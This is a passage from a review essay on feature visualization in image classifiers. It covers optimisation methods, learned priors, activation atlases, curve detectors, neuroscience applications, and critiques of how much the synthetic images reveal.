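$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[a(t(x))\big]$$

In practice, each step uses one random transformation, and many steps together approximate the average. Researchers at Google introduced the simplest version, a random shift known as jitter, in 2015. Others added small rotations and changes of scale.

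Jitter works well against checkerboards because they depend on the positions of the filters, not on the content of the image. In the three-pixel filter example, the gradient alternates between 1 and 2. If the image moves by one pixel, the pixels that received 1 receive 2 and those that received 2 receive 1, so over many steps they all receive 1.5 on average. Herdt and colleagues used the same principle to clean up gradients inside a network, averaging four copies of the gradient shifted by up to one pixel in each direction. For their 2×2 filter, this gives every pixel 0.5.

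Mahendran and Vedaldi compared images for the "tree frog" class of AlexNet with and without jitter, and found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures. According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a more general method of reducing high frequencies. Jitter doesn't penalise sharp edges as a blur does, because a sharp edge still excites an edge detector after moving a few pixels. But jitter also removes any pattern that excites the unit only in one exact position, even if the unit's response to it is genuine.

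### Searching among realistic images

Penalties and transformations contain no information about what a pepper looks like. A learned prior does, at least implicitly, because it comes from training on photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used an image generator, a network $G$ that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They optimised the code instead of the pixels:

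$$y^* = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\;\big[a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\big]$$

Backpropagation runs from the unit to the picture, then through the generator to the code $y$. The search can reach only pictures that the generator can produce, and changing one number in the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way.

The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations they produce in fc6, the first of CaffeNet's three fully connected layers. Its training rewarded similarity to the original in pixels and in CaffeNet's activations. It also rewarded reconstructions that a second network, trained to tell them from real photographs, classified as real. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range typical of photographs, which improved the pictures considerably. Generators for the convolutional layers produced repeated fragments,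 while the one for fc6 produced coherent objects, probably because every number in fc6 depends on the whole image.

A generator trained on photographs might make any unit appear to detect well-formed objects. To test this, the team trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each: the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered version of each. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the quarters for the first classifier, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. They used the same generator to visualise all the class units. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often looked coherent and sharp.

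This is good evidence that the generator doesn't force every picture to look natural, but the test was fairly coarse. The alterations affected every photograph in a class, the classifiers had the same architecture as the network behind the generator, and the team judged the results by eye. Picture quality was lower for InceptionV1 and lower still for ResNet50. The generator also drew the faces of people and animals badly, so its picture for a neuron that detects faces might not show a recognisable face. Activation strength can't be used to spot such failures, since the team found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognisable the picture was.

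The pictures also lacked variety. For the cardoon, a relative of the thistle, different random starts all led to a close-up of the plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating the search as sampling from a probability distribution. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image and $p(y \mid x)$ the classifier's probability that it belongs to class $y$, then the images of that class follow the distribution $p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. Each step changes the image by the sum of three parts:

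$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

$\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the image. The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards realistic images in general, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards the chosen class, and the random noise adds variety. Older methods are special cases of this formula. Setting $\epsilon_1$ to zero and leaving out the noise gives plain activation maximisation, which produces meaningless patterns. L2 decay corresponds to a very simple $p(x)$, in which pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image.

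Nobody can write down $p(x)$ for photographs, but the formula needs only its gradient. A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from images, provides an approximation. If $R(x)$ is its cleaned-up version of $x$ and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise it learned to remove, then

$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

The direction from an image to its cleaned-up version leads towards more probable images. Following this direction worked poorly on pixels, so Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to the generator's code instead. The results were much more varied. For a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier work had labelled a face detector, they included human faces, dog faces and things that only vaguely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. With a large $\epsilon_1$, the pictures became generic and lost the features of the class.

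### Changing the variables of the search

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used no learned prior for most of their images. They kept the same objective but optimised Fourier coefficients instead of pixel values. These coefficients give the strength of each wave in the image. In photographs, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, so they scaled the coefficients to give all frequencies equal energy.

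Suppose a wave of frequency $f$ has strength $c$, and the program stores it as $u$, with $c = u/f$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to $c$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $u$ is $g/f$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes $u$ by $\eta g/f$. The wave itself then changes by

$$\Delta c = \frac{\Delta u}{f} = \frac{\eta\, g}{f^2}$$

With equal gradients, a plain gradient step moves a wave with $f = 10$ one hundredth as much as a wave with $f = 1$. The published method uses Adam, which rescales the step for each variable so that $u$ changes by about the same amount at every frequency. The division by $f$ remains, so the finer wave moves roughly one tenth as much.

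Colours need similar treatment, because in photographs a pixel with a lot of red usually has a lot of green and blue too. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and replaced red, green and blue with three uncorrelated mixtures of them. They used a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the covariance matrix of the colours into a matrix $L$ times its transpose. If a colour is $Lv$, a plain gradient step on $v$ changes the colour by the covariance matrix times the original gradient. Changes common in photographs, such as all three colours getting brighter together, therefore happen faster than rare ones.

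In optimisation, this technique is known as preconditioning. Some earlier methods did something similar by blurring the gradient instead of the image. Blurring the image repeatedly weakens fine detail, while blurring the gradient only slows the growth of that detail, so a fine pattern still forms if the gradient consistently favours it.

It is unclear whether preconditioning is a regulariser, because it doesn't change which images are maxima. If a unit has a single peak, preconditioning would only change how quickly the search gets there, but if it has many, preconditioning can also change which one the search reaches from a given start. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found evidence for both views. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was heading very slowly for a similar result. But preconditioning still seemed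 to reduce high-frequency patterns when they switched off all other regularisers. The question matters less if the search stops after a fixed number of steps. Fine patterns grow more slowly with preconditioning, so stopping early limits them whether or not they would have appeared eventually.

### The 2017 recipe

For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the optimisation ran for 2,560 steps in the decorrelated Fourier space, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step, the program transformed the image in this order:

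1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Later experiments with people tested this method. Borowski and colleagues used it to make their synthetic images for InceptionV1, so their results don't automatically apply to images from a generator or to methods introduced from 2023 on.

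The recipe has no learned prior, and its only assumptions about photographs concern frequencies and colours. If a synthetic image shows fur, the fur almost certainly comes from the network, because nothing else in the procedure contains information about fur. However, Borowski and colleagues raise the possibility that networks are sensitive to features people cannot perceive, as adversarial examples might suggest. In that case, some of the "noise" that the recipe removes is part of what the unit responds to, and the image shows only the part that people can recognise.

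Stronger priors make the images more realistic, but make it harder to tell where the content comes from. In their 2016 paper on generators, Nguyen and colleagues argued that if a synthetic image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. This argument works well for an image made without a learned prior. But their generator had learned from photographs, in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might add the grass even if the unit responds only to the mower. The 2019 survey acknowledges that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a feature in the image comes from the prior, the network or both.

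## What have feature visualizations been used for?

Researchers have used feature visualizations to find faults in classifiers, map what the layers of a network detect, explain how units build on one another, and drive neurons in living brains. The images usually gave researchers a hypothesis. Its reliability depended on how else they tested it, and in some cases they did not test it further.

### Dumbbells with arms attached

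If an image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, the network may have learned that grass is part of a lawn mower. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, describes a real case. The images for a Google network's "dumbbell" class showed dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached.

They suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They used no learned prior, only a constraint that neighbouring pixels be correlated as in photographs, so the arms almost certainly came from the network. But the post reports neither how many of the training photographs contain arms nor how far the "dumbbell" score falls when the arm is cropped out. Both would have been fairly easy to check. Without these checks, we know that arms raise the score, but not whether the network misclassifies dumbbells lying on the floor.

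The same post introduced the technique that Google later released as DeepDream. It starts from a photograph instead of noise and amplifies whatever a whole layer detects in it. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first step makes it more birdlike, the layer then responds more strongly to the bird, and so on until a detailed bird appears. Lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers added whole objects. A network trained mostly on pictures of animals filled a cloudy sky with animals. The photograph also affected which objects appeared. Towers and pagodas tended to grow along horizons, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

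Mordvintsev and colleagues used these pictures to get a rough sense of how abstract a layer's features are. The pictures show little about any single unit, because the whole layer contributes to them. They were more influential outside research. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) says the code "grew into a small art movement".

### From edges to objects

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* applied the method to individual channels throughout InceptionV1 and described the network as detecting first edges, then textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally whole objects. The channels of the first two Inception modules, mixed3a and mixed3b, mostly show textures that cover a small area. One would expect this order from the architecture, since later units depend on a larger area of the image and combine the results of more operations. The five names, though, describe how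 the pictures look to people.

The connections between units provide independent support. By following the weights, Olah and colleagues found that the network detects a dog's head by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car by combining wheels and windows.

Claims of this kind are hard to check if every reader has to make the images first. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website that opened in April 2020, offered ready-made images for every significant layer and neuron of eight widely studied vision networks (the announcement also says nine). Making such a collection can take hundreds of GPU hours. Every unit has its own link, so a researcher who claims that unit 447 of mixed4c detects cars can link to that unit. According to InfoQ (2020), the site also has photographs that strongly activate each unit and plots of how units respond to families of artificial images.

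OpenAI credits this kind of quick browsing with the discovery of "high-low frequency detectors", units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and a smooth area on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected them, and think they help the network find the outline of an object in front of a blurred background. This is a good argument for exploring a network with pictures, since nobody would have tested for a feature they had not thought of. However, the researchers also looked at photographs, so it is less clear how much the synthetic images contributed.

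### Activation atlases

Going through thousands of units one by one gives no overview, and networks rarely use a unit on its own. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, therefore made images for combinations of activations that occur in practice. They built each atlas in four steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1. For each photograph, record the activations of all channels in a layer at one random position. With 512 channels, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
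2. Use UMAP, an algorithm that reduces many dimensions to two, to place similar lists close together on a plane.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
4. Make a synthetic image for each average.

The last step should reward the right mixture of channels as well as strong activations. If $v$ is the average and $h$ the list of activations that the synthetic image produces at some position, the objective is

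$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert)^n} = \lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert \cos^{n+1}\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$. With $n = 0$ this is the ordinary dot product, and activations at an angle of 60° score half as much as equally strong ones in exactly the right direction. With $n = 3$ they score only a sixteenth as much. The team also estimated which class scores each cell raises, and labelled the cell with the class it supports most.

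In the atlas for mixed4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, the ground under them, sand and finally water. The water region supports "seashore", but also "starfish" and "sea lion", although its images contain no animals. For "fireboat", the atlas for mixed4d shows separate clusters of windows, crane-like structures and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more than "fireboat", so the network needs the background to tell the two apart.

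Carter and colleagues used the atlases to predict mistakes and then tested their predictions. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side contained something round, shiny and metallic that also supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Another pattern, which separated "great white shark" from "grey whale", seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

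To test how reliable this was, the team tried ten such patches per comparison on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches produced the intended mistake in about two out of five photographs, or one in two when the team chose the best corner and size. The team also tried patches of random noise, to make sure that the pasted pictures did more than cover part of the object. Patches that an algorithm optimises for this purpose work far more reliably, but people worked these out from their understanding of the network.

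This is much stronger evidence than the dumbbells, because the researchers predicted what would happen to new images and counted how often they were right. It still doesn't show how much the synthetic images contributed. The cells came with class labels, so someone who read "baseball" on a cell that supports "great white shark" could have had the same idea without seeing the picture. The researchers also note that many comparisons reveal no such patch.

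Noodles had a weaker effect. They make the network more likely to choose "wok" over "frying pan", which OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* gives as an example of a spurious correlation. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

An atlas can only show activations that its sample of photographs produces. It also depends on UMAP's settings and the grid size. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. Comparing two slightly different networks by their atlases is therefore nearly impossible.

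### Curve detectors

Olah's group wanted to explain InceptionV1 in terms of circuits, which are small sets of units together with the weights that connect them. This requires units whose meaning people can describe, and many researchers doubted that such units were common. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose a case simple enough to test thoroughly, a group of ten units in the layer mixed3b that seemed to detect curves, each at a different orientation.

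The feature visualizations always showed curves, even when a diversity term forced the images to differ. This makes a second, equally strong preference unlikely, but a unit could still behave differently at the moderate activations that photographs usually produce. Cammarata and colleagues and Olah and colleagues therefore gave six other lines of evidence:

1. **Photographs at all levels of activation.** One of the units, number 379, fired in only 11% of cases. Clear curves excited it most, and flat or slightly rotated curves excited it weakly. Its most negative values, before the network replaced them with zero, came from curves more than 45° away from its preferred orientation.
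2. **Drawings.** Simple drawn curves raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect.
3. **Rotation.** When the team rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation took over.
4. **Incoming weights.** The strong positive weights from an earlier curve detector lie along the shape of a curve.
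5. **Outgoing weights.** Later units that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the outputs of the curve detectors.
6. **A copy built by hand.** The team set the weights of a small network according to their explanation. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues report that its units respond to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the originals.

The team used feature visualizations to check whether unit 379 was a clock detector, because many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks. For each photograph, they multiplied the activations in the layer below by the weights leading to unit 379, and made a feature visualization of the result. These images showed that the shapes influencing the unit were curves.

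Other findings would have been hard to guess from a feature visualization. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The first two groups accounted for only 55% of the unit's total output. Some of the rest came from curves too faint for Cammarata to notice, and the team attributes the remainder to noise and labelling errors. The team also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

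The synthetic images show short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect that is less obvious elsewhere and that the team calls "combing". Wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces might explain it, but the team did not clearly favour any explanation.

Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of these units at first glance, then spent months confirming and refining that understanding. Curves suited such a study because they are easy to draw and appear early in the network. Drawing test images for a dog-head detector is much harder, although Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model of a dog.

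### Images for living brains

Neuroscientists can't calculate the gradient of a living cell's response. In 2019, three groups found ways to make feature visualizations for living cells without that gradient, and then measured how the cells responded to the images.

For *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues recorded cells in the primary visual cortex of mice while the animals looked at natural images for half a second each. They then trained a convolutional network to predict the responses, with three convolutional layers shared by all cells and a separate linear output for each cell. Overnight, they used activation maximisation on this network to produce a "most exciting image" for each cell. The next day they showed these images to the same mice, along with the images that a linear model predicted would excite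 each cell most.

The team's preprint, *Inception in visual cortex*, reports that the cells responded significantly more strongly to the network's images than to those from a linear model. A linear model can only produce an image proportional to its filter, so the network had captured something about the cells that no single filter could. The team told Medical Xpress (2019) that some cells preferred checkerboards or sharp corners to the simple edges one would expect from textbooks.

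*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a later experiment on mice, synthesised several different images that should all excite the same cell. For comparison, the researchers also altered the cell's most exciting image in random directions, making smaller changes in pixel values than those separating it from the synthesised images. In the living brain, the randomly altered images produced on average only 55% of the response to the synthesised ones. The model had therefore correctly predicted which changes affect a cell's response. The results for individual cells were noisier, with a significant difference in 36.8% of them, or 20.8% after correction for the number of tests.

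In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded from macaque V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, and used AlexNet's internal activations to predict the activity at each recording site. They synthesised images to push a site's firing rate above its natural maximum, an aim their earlier conference paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), calls "stretch". Another aim was to control many sites at once. The images drove the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. Control over whole populations was better than any before it but "not yet perfect".

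The natural maximum in such an experiment depends on which images the animal has seen. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses recordings from three of these monkeys, describes a comparison set of 640 grey images of 3D objects on random backgrounds. The researchers showed each image at least 31 times and averaged the responses, so a high firing rate is unlikely to be due to chance. But a larger set of photographs might have included some that excited the sites more.

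Carlos Ponce, Will Xiao and colleagues at Harvard optimised images using the responses of living cells directly, without a model of the cell. Their program used an image generator that takes a code as input, as Nguyen's group had done for artificial networks. The program showed the generated images to a macaque, kept the codes that produced the strongest responses, and recombined and mutated them to make the next set. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) report in *XDream* that this method found images that strongly activated cells in the macaque's visual cortex. They then tested it on units of artificial networks, where they could run far more experiments than with living cells. As with artificial networks, some of what the images show may come from the generator rather than the cell.

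A strong response confirms that the image excites the cell, but doesn't show what else would. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a newer study of macaques, notes that most cells in visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A cell's least exciting image can also be informative. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* found that, for some V4 cells, the images that suppressed the response contained patterns as coherent as those in the most exciting images.

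### Uses since 2025

Recent work mostly applies activation maximisation to targets other than single units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations using a few features at a time. In InceptionV1, these features include curve detectors for orientations that no unit in layer mixed3b had seemed to detect.

*SALVE* (December 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, and made an image for the feature most associated with golf balls. Circular shapes emerged from the noise first, followed by the texture of a golf ball. A saliency map for a photograph of a golf ball highlighted the ball. The paper then edited the classifier's weights to test whether such features affect its decisions. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and left the other classes nearly unchanged.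 For a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, strengthening the "golf ball" feature changed the classifier's answer from "church" to "golf ball".

The edits are convincing evidence that these features matter. The synthetic image added little, because the feature's high average activation for golf balls had already made it stand out. Photographs revealed a more surprising feature, shared by churches and column-shaped petrol pumps.

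*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) used synthetic images to help expose a problem with concept directions, which are combinations of activations that are supposed to represent something like "car". Researchers usually find a concept direction by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the activations for photographs with cars from those for photographs without them. The team saw vegetation and pieces of road in the synthetic image for "car", and water and grass in the images for "boat" and "horse". This suggests that the directions partly represented the objects' usual surroundings.

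To test whether the probes relied on the background, the team collected photographs without cars that the car probe had wrongly classified as containing them, and trained a second probe to detect those photographs. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way, without any examples of the concept itself, identified the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. When the team removed the second probe's direction from the first's, the vegetation and road largely disappeared from the image for "car".

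The photographs that best matched each direction pointed to the same problem, so it could have been found without the synthetic images. Maps of the image regions that the probe for "building" relied on highlighted the upper corners of photographs, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. This reliance on the corners was hard to see with the other methods, including the synthetic images.

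In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues asked four pathologists to name the tissue in real and synthetic microscope images. They generated the synthetic images from a classifier of nine types of bowel tissue, built on a large pathology model. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 for the real images and 0.31 for synthetic images that maximised a class score. Fat and clusters of immune cells remained recognisable, but the pathologists often disagreed about smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumours.

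Activation atlases did better, with a kappa of 0.58 for the same tissue types. For cancers, kappa ranged from 0.82 with a few broad groups to 0.11 with finely divided ones. Gustav and colleagues argue that this reflects genuine ambiguity, since pathologists also disagree more about real images of closely related cancers. That could plausibly explain the differences between tasks, but it can't explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31, where the tissue types were the same and only the kind of image changed.

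Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used feature visualization to study the brain without recording from one. They used TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts brain scans from the activations of a video network. They chose seven areas of the visual cortex and optimised images to raise the predicted activity in one area relative to the rest. They did not use a learned prior, which could have added faces to the images.

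The images for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, contained eyes, noses and mouths. From V1 to V4, the patterns became larger and more organised, as neuroscientists would expect. Other results were less clear. Images for an area that responds to places showed parallel lines but no recognisable scenes, and the image for V3 produced a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179).

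The best image for the face area had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. A drawing of a face reached 0.039 and random noise −0.020. The comparison used only one photograph. Bladon and Bent interpret the gap as a sign that optimisation finds patterns more extreme than anything in natural images. The most face-like image did not have the highest predicted response. All these responses are model predictions, and Bladon and Bent leave the comparison with real brain scans to future work.

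## Why were the images trusted, and why was their value not measured with people before 2020?

Researchers used feature visualizations for about a decade before anyone measured how well people understand them, even though some had doubts about the images. Most of the reasons for trusting the images concerned how optimisation works, not what viewers learn from them.

### Causes and correlates

People trusted the images mainly because of the argument that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with its activation. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs' eyes. If $e$ and $s$ are the amounts of eye and snout in an image, each between 0 and 1, the activation might be $a = 5e$. Photographs of dogs usually show both, so the photographs that activate the unit most would contain whole faces, and a viewer couldn't tell which part mattered. Activation maximisation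 follows the gradient, which is 5 for eyes and 0 for snouts, so it adds eyes but not snouts.

Olah and colleagues therefore wrote in 2020 that feature visualization "establishes a causal link". Getting similar evidence from photographs takes extra work, such as covering the snout and measuring the activation again.

The argument is weaker when several features matter to different degrees. Suppose snouts have a small effect, so that $a = 5e + 0.5s$. The activation is now highest when $e$ and $s$ are both 1, exactly as it would be if snouts mattered as much as eyes, and the image shows a complete face in both cases. Optimisation can leave out what has no effect, but it doesn't necessarily reveal which of the remaining features matter most. (A limit on the overall contrast of the image, instead of on each feature, would favour the eyes.)

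Olah and colleagues based their claim on the idea that everything in the image is there because it made the unit fire more. However, regularisers also shape the image, and a diversity term can add unrelated details. Even a perfect image helps only if people can tell from it what makes the unit fire. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) called people's ability to do this "a crucial unknown factor" and tested it by covering parts of photographs.

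### Questions that photographs cannot answer

Optimisation can also answer questions for which a dataset may hold no suitable photograph. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised images for two units at once to see how the units interact. When they combined a unit for black-and-white images with one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. Optimisation can also show how an image would have to change for another unit to respond to it, or how a unit's preferred image changes during training.

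Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noted that weakly regularised images avoid misleading correlations but have less to do with the images a network meets in real use. They therefore checked their hypotheses against photographs, as they did with the unit that turned out to respond to fur. In the 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues considered the combination of synthetic images and photographs "already quite a strong argument". The synthetic image shows what causes the unit to activate, and the photographs show how it behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else. For example, their image for a dog-head unit had an impossible geometry, but they found it very informative, and the photographs confirmed their reading.

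Using photographs and synthetic images together is sensible. But researchers used the photographs to check the synthetic images rather than as an alternative to them, which may help explain why nobody compared the two.

People also had reason to trust the images because similar features seemed to appear in different networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet50, and saw some low-level features recur in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. This makes it less likely that the features were accidents of one network. But they called their evidence "anecdotal", and warned that two units can respond to much the same photographs while detecting different things, such as the texture of fur and the whole body of a dog. To the extent that they recognised the features from synthetic images,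 an artefact of the visualisation method could also recur across networks.

### Interpretability as a natural science

By 2020, Olah and colleagues knew that some people considered this research too qualitative. They said the field lacked what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared view of what to study, which methods to use and how to judge the results. Researchers from deep learning tended to want benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed a third standard, that of natural science. Researchers would study a network as biologists study an organism, and make claims that observations could refute. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights.

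"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) compares visualizations of networks to the microscope. It says the microscope had little scientific impact for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The paper notes that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result and "that didn't stop it from changing the world". It also presents its general claims about networks as speculative, following the example of Theodor Schwann's 1839 cell theory, which contained two claims that survived and one that was badly wrong.

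The disagreement with those who wanted user studies is partly about what to evaluate. A user study tests whether a method is useful, whereas Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether particular statements about a network are true. This distinction is reasonable because a method can help people on average and still mislead them about a given unit. The work on curve detectors showed how thoroughly a team can test a claim about a few units.

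However, this defence covers only claims that researchers have tested in other ways. Most readers see only a picture, and no one will spend months studying every channel. How often people reach the right conclusion from the picture alone is also an empirical question, and researchers can't answer it by closely studying a few chosen units.

### Hand-picked examples and adjustable methods

In 2015, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte asked whether the attractive images in publications were representative of a network's other units. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reduced this problem in 2017 by publishing images for every channel, so readers could check for themselves, though only by eye. Borowski and colleagues later cited Kriegeskorte's concern and included both hand-picked and randomly chosen channels in their experiments.

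Choosing the method can introduce bias even if the researchers show every unit. An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems describes two kinds of optimisation: the program adjusts the pixels to excite a unit, and the researchers adjust the program until the images make sense to them. They usually don't specify the procedure in advance. Yosinski's group, for example, chose its four settings from 300 by looking at the results.

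The essay compares this to a psychologist who tries several statistical analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. Such exploration is legitimate, but it can't confirm a hypothesis. If researchers keep only the methods that produce intelligible images, the images are poor evidence that the network itself is intelligible. At best they show the most intelligible part of what a unit does.

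This objection is convincing against general claims about how understandable networks are, but weaker against claims about a particular unit. Tuning can make all the units look tidier than they are. But in the 2017 work, the same settings produced fur for one channel and balls for another, so that difference must come largely from the network.

### What a maximum leaves out

Zimmermann and colleagues also note that a unit's extreme responses reveal little about the rest of its behaviour. A unit might respond at 70% of its maximum to something that never appears in the optimised image, as Borowski and colleagues also note.

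The image that maximises a unit's activation can even look unlike the things the unit normally detects. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit detects random noise, like the static on an old television. Each pixel value in this noise follows a bell curve centred on mid-grey. If the unit's activation measures how probable an image is under this distribution, a plain grey square activates it most, because mid-grey is the most probable value for every pixel.

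Yet random noise almost never looks like a grey square. Measure distances in standard deviations of a single pixel value. For an image with 150,528 values, the typical distance from uniform grey is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

and nearly all samples lie within a few units of that distance. Someone who saw only the optimised image would conclude that the unit detects blank surfaces. The example is artificial, and trained units may rarely behave this way, but it shows that a correct maximum can still give the wrong idea.

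### Do the understandable units matter?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether units with a clear meaning are especially important to a network. For each unit they calculated a class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while one that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1.

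The team then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the drop (0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to reduce performance less. This was mainly due to the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels reduced performance no more than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that search for a unit's optimal input, including activation maximisation, "may be misleading".

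That goes further than their data allow, as they partly acknowledge. They measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A curve detector responds to curves in many classes, so it could have low class selectivity even though its synthetic image is easy to understand. Removing one unit may also do little damage because other units do the same job.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided that second problem in another experiment by discouraging class selectivity during training. This did little harm to the networks' performance, and some performed better. However, they also cite work on language models in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. This dispute is about which units are worth studying, and a synthetic image can describe a unit accurately even if the unit is unimportant.

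### Scoring units against labels

To score people's interpretations, researchers need a right answer. A class unit has an obvious candidate, since the "dumbbell" unit is supposed to respond to dumbbells. But nobody has decided what a channel in the middle of the network should detect, so if one person says "fur" and another says "dog's head", researchers have no label to check the answers against.

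Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, dealt with this by comparing units with a large set of labelled concepts. They observed that visualizations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted", and wanted to remove that step. Their dataset, Broden, combines collections of photographs with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, many of them for individual pixels. For each unit, the method works as follows:

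1. Run all the photographs through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of each photograph and mark the regions above that level.
3. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for every concept.

The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

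where $M_k(x)$ is the marked region in photograph $x$ and $L_c(x)$ the labelled one. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "cat" covers 50, and 30 pixels belong to both, the score is 30/120, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. That is a low bar, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. They report that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

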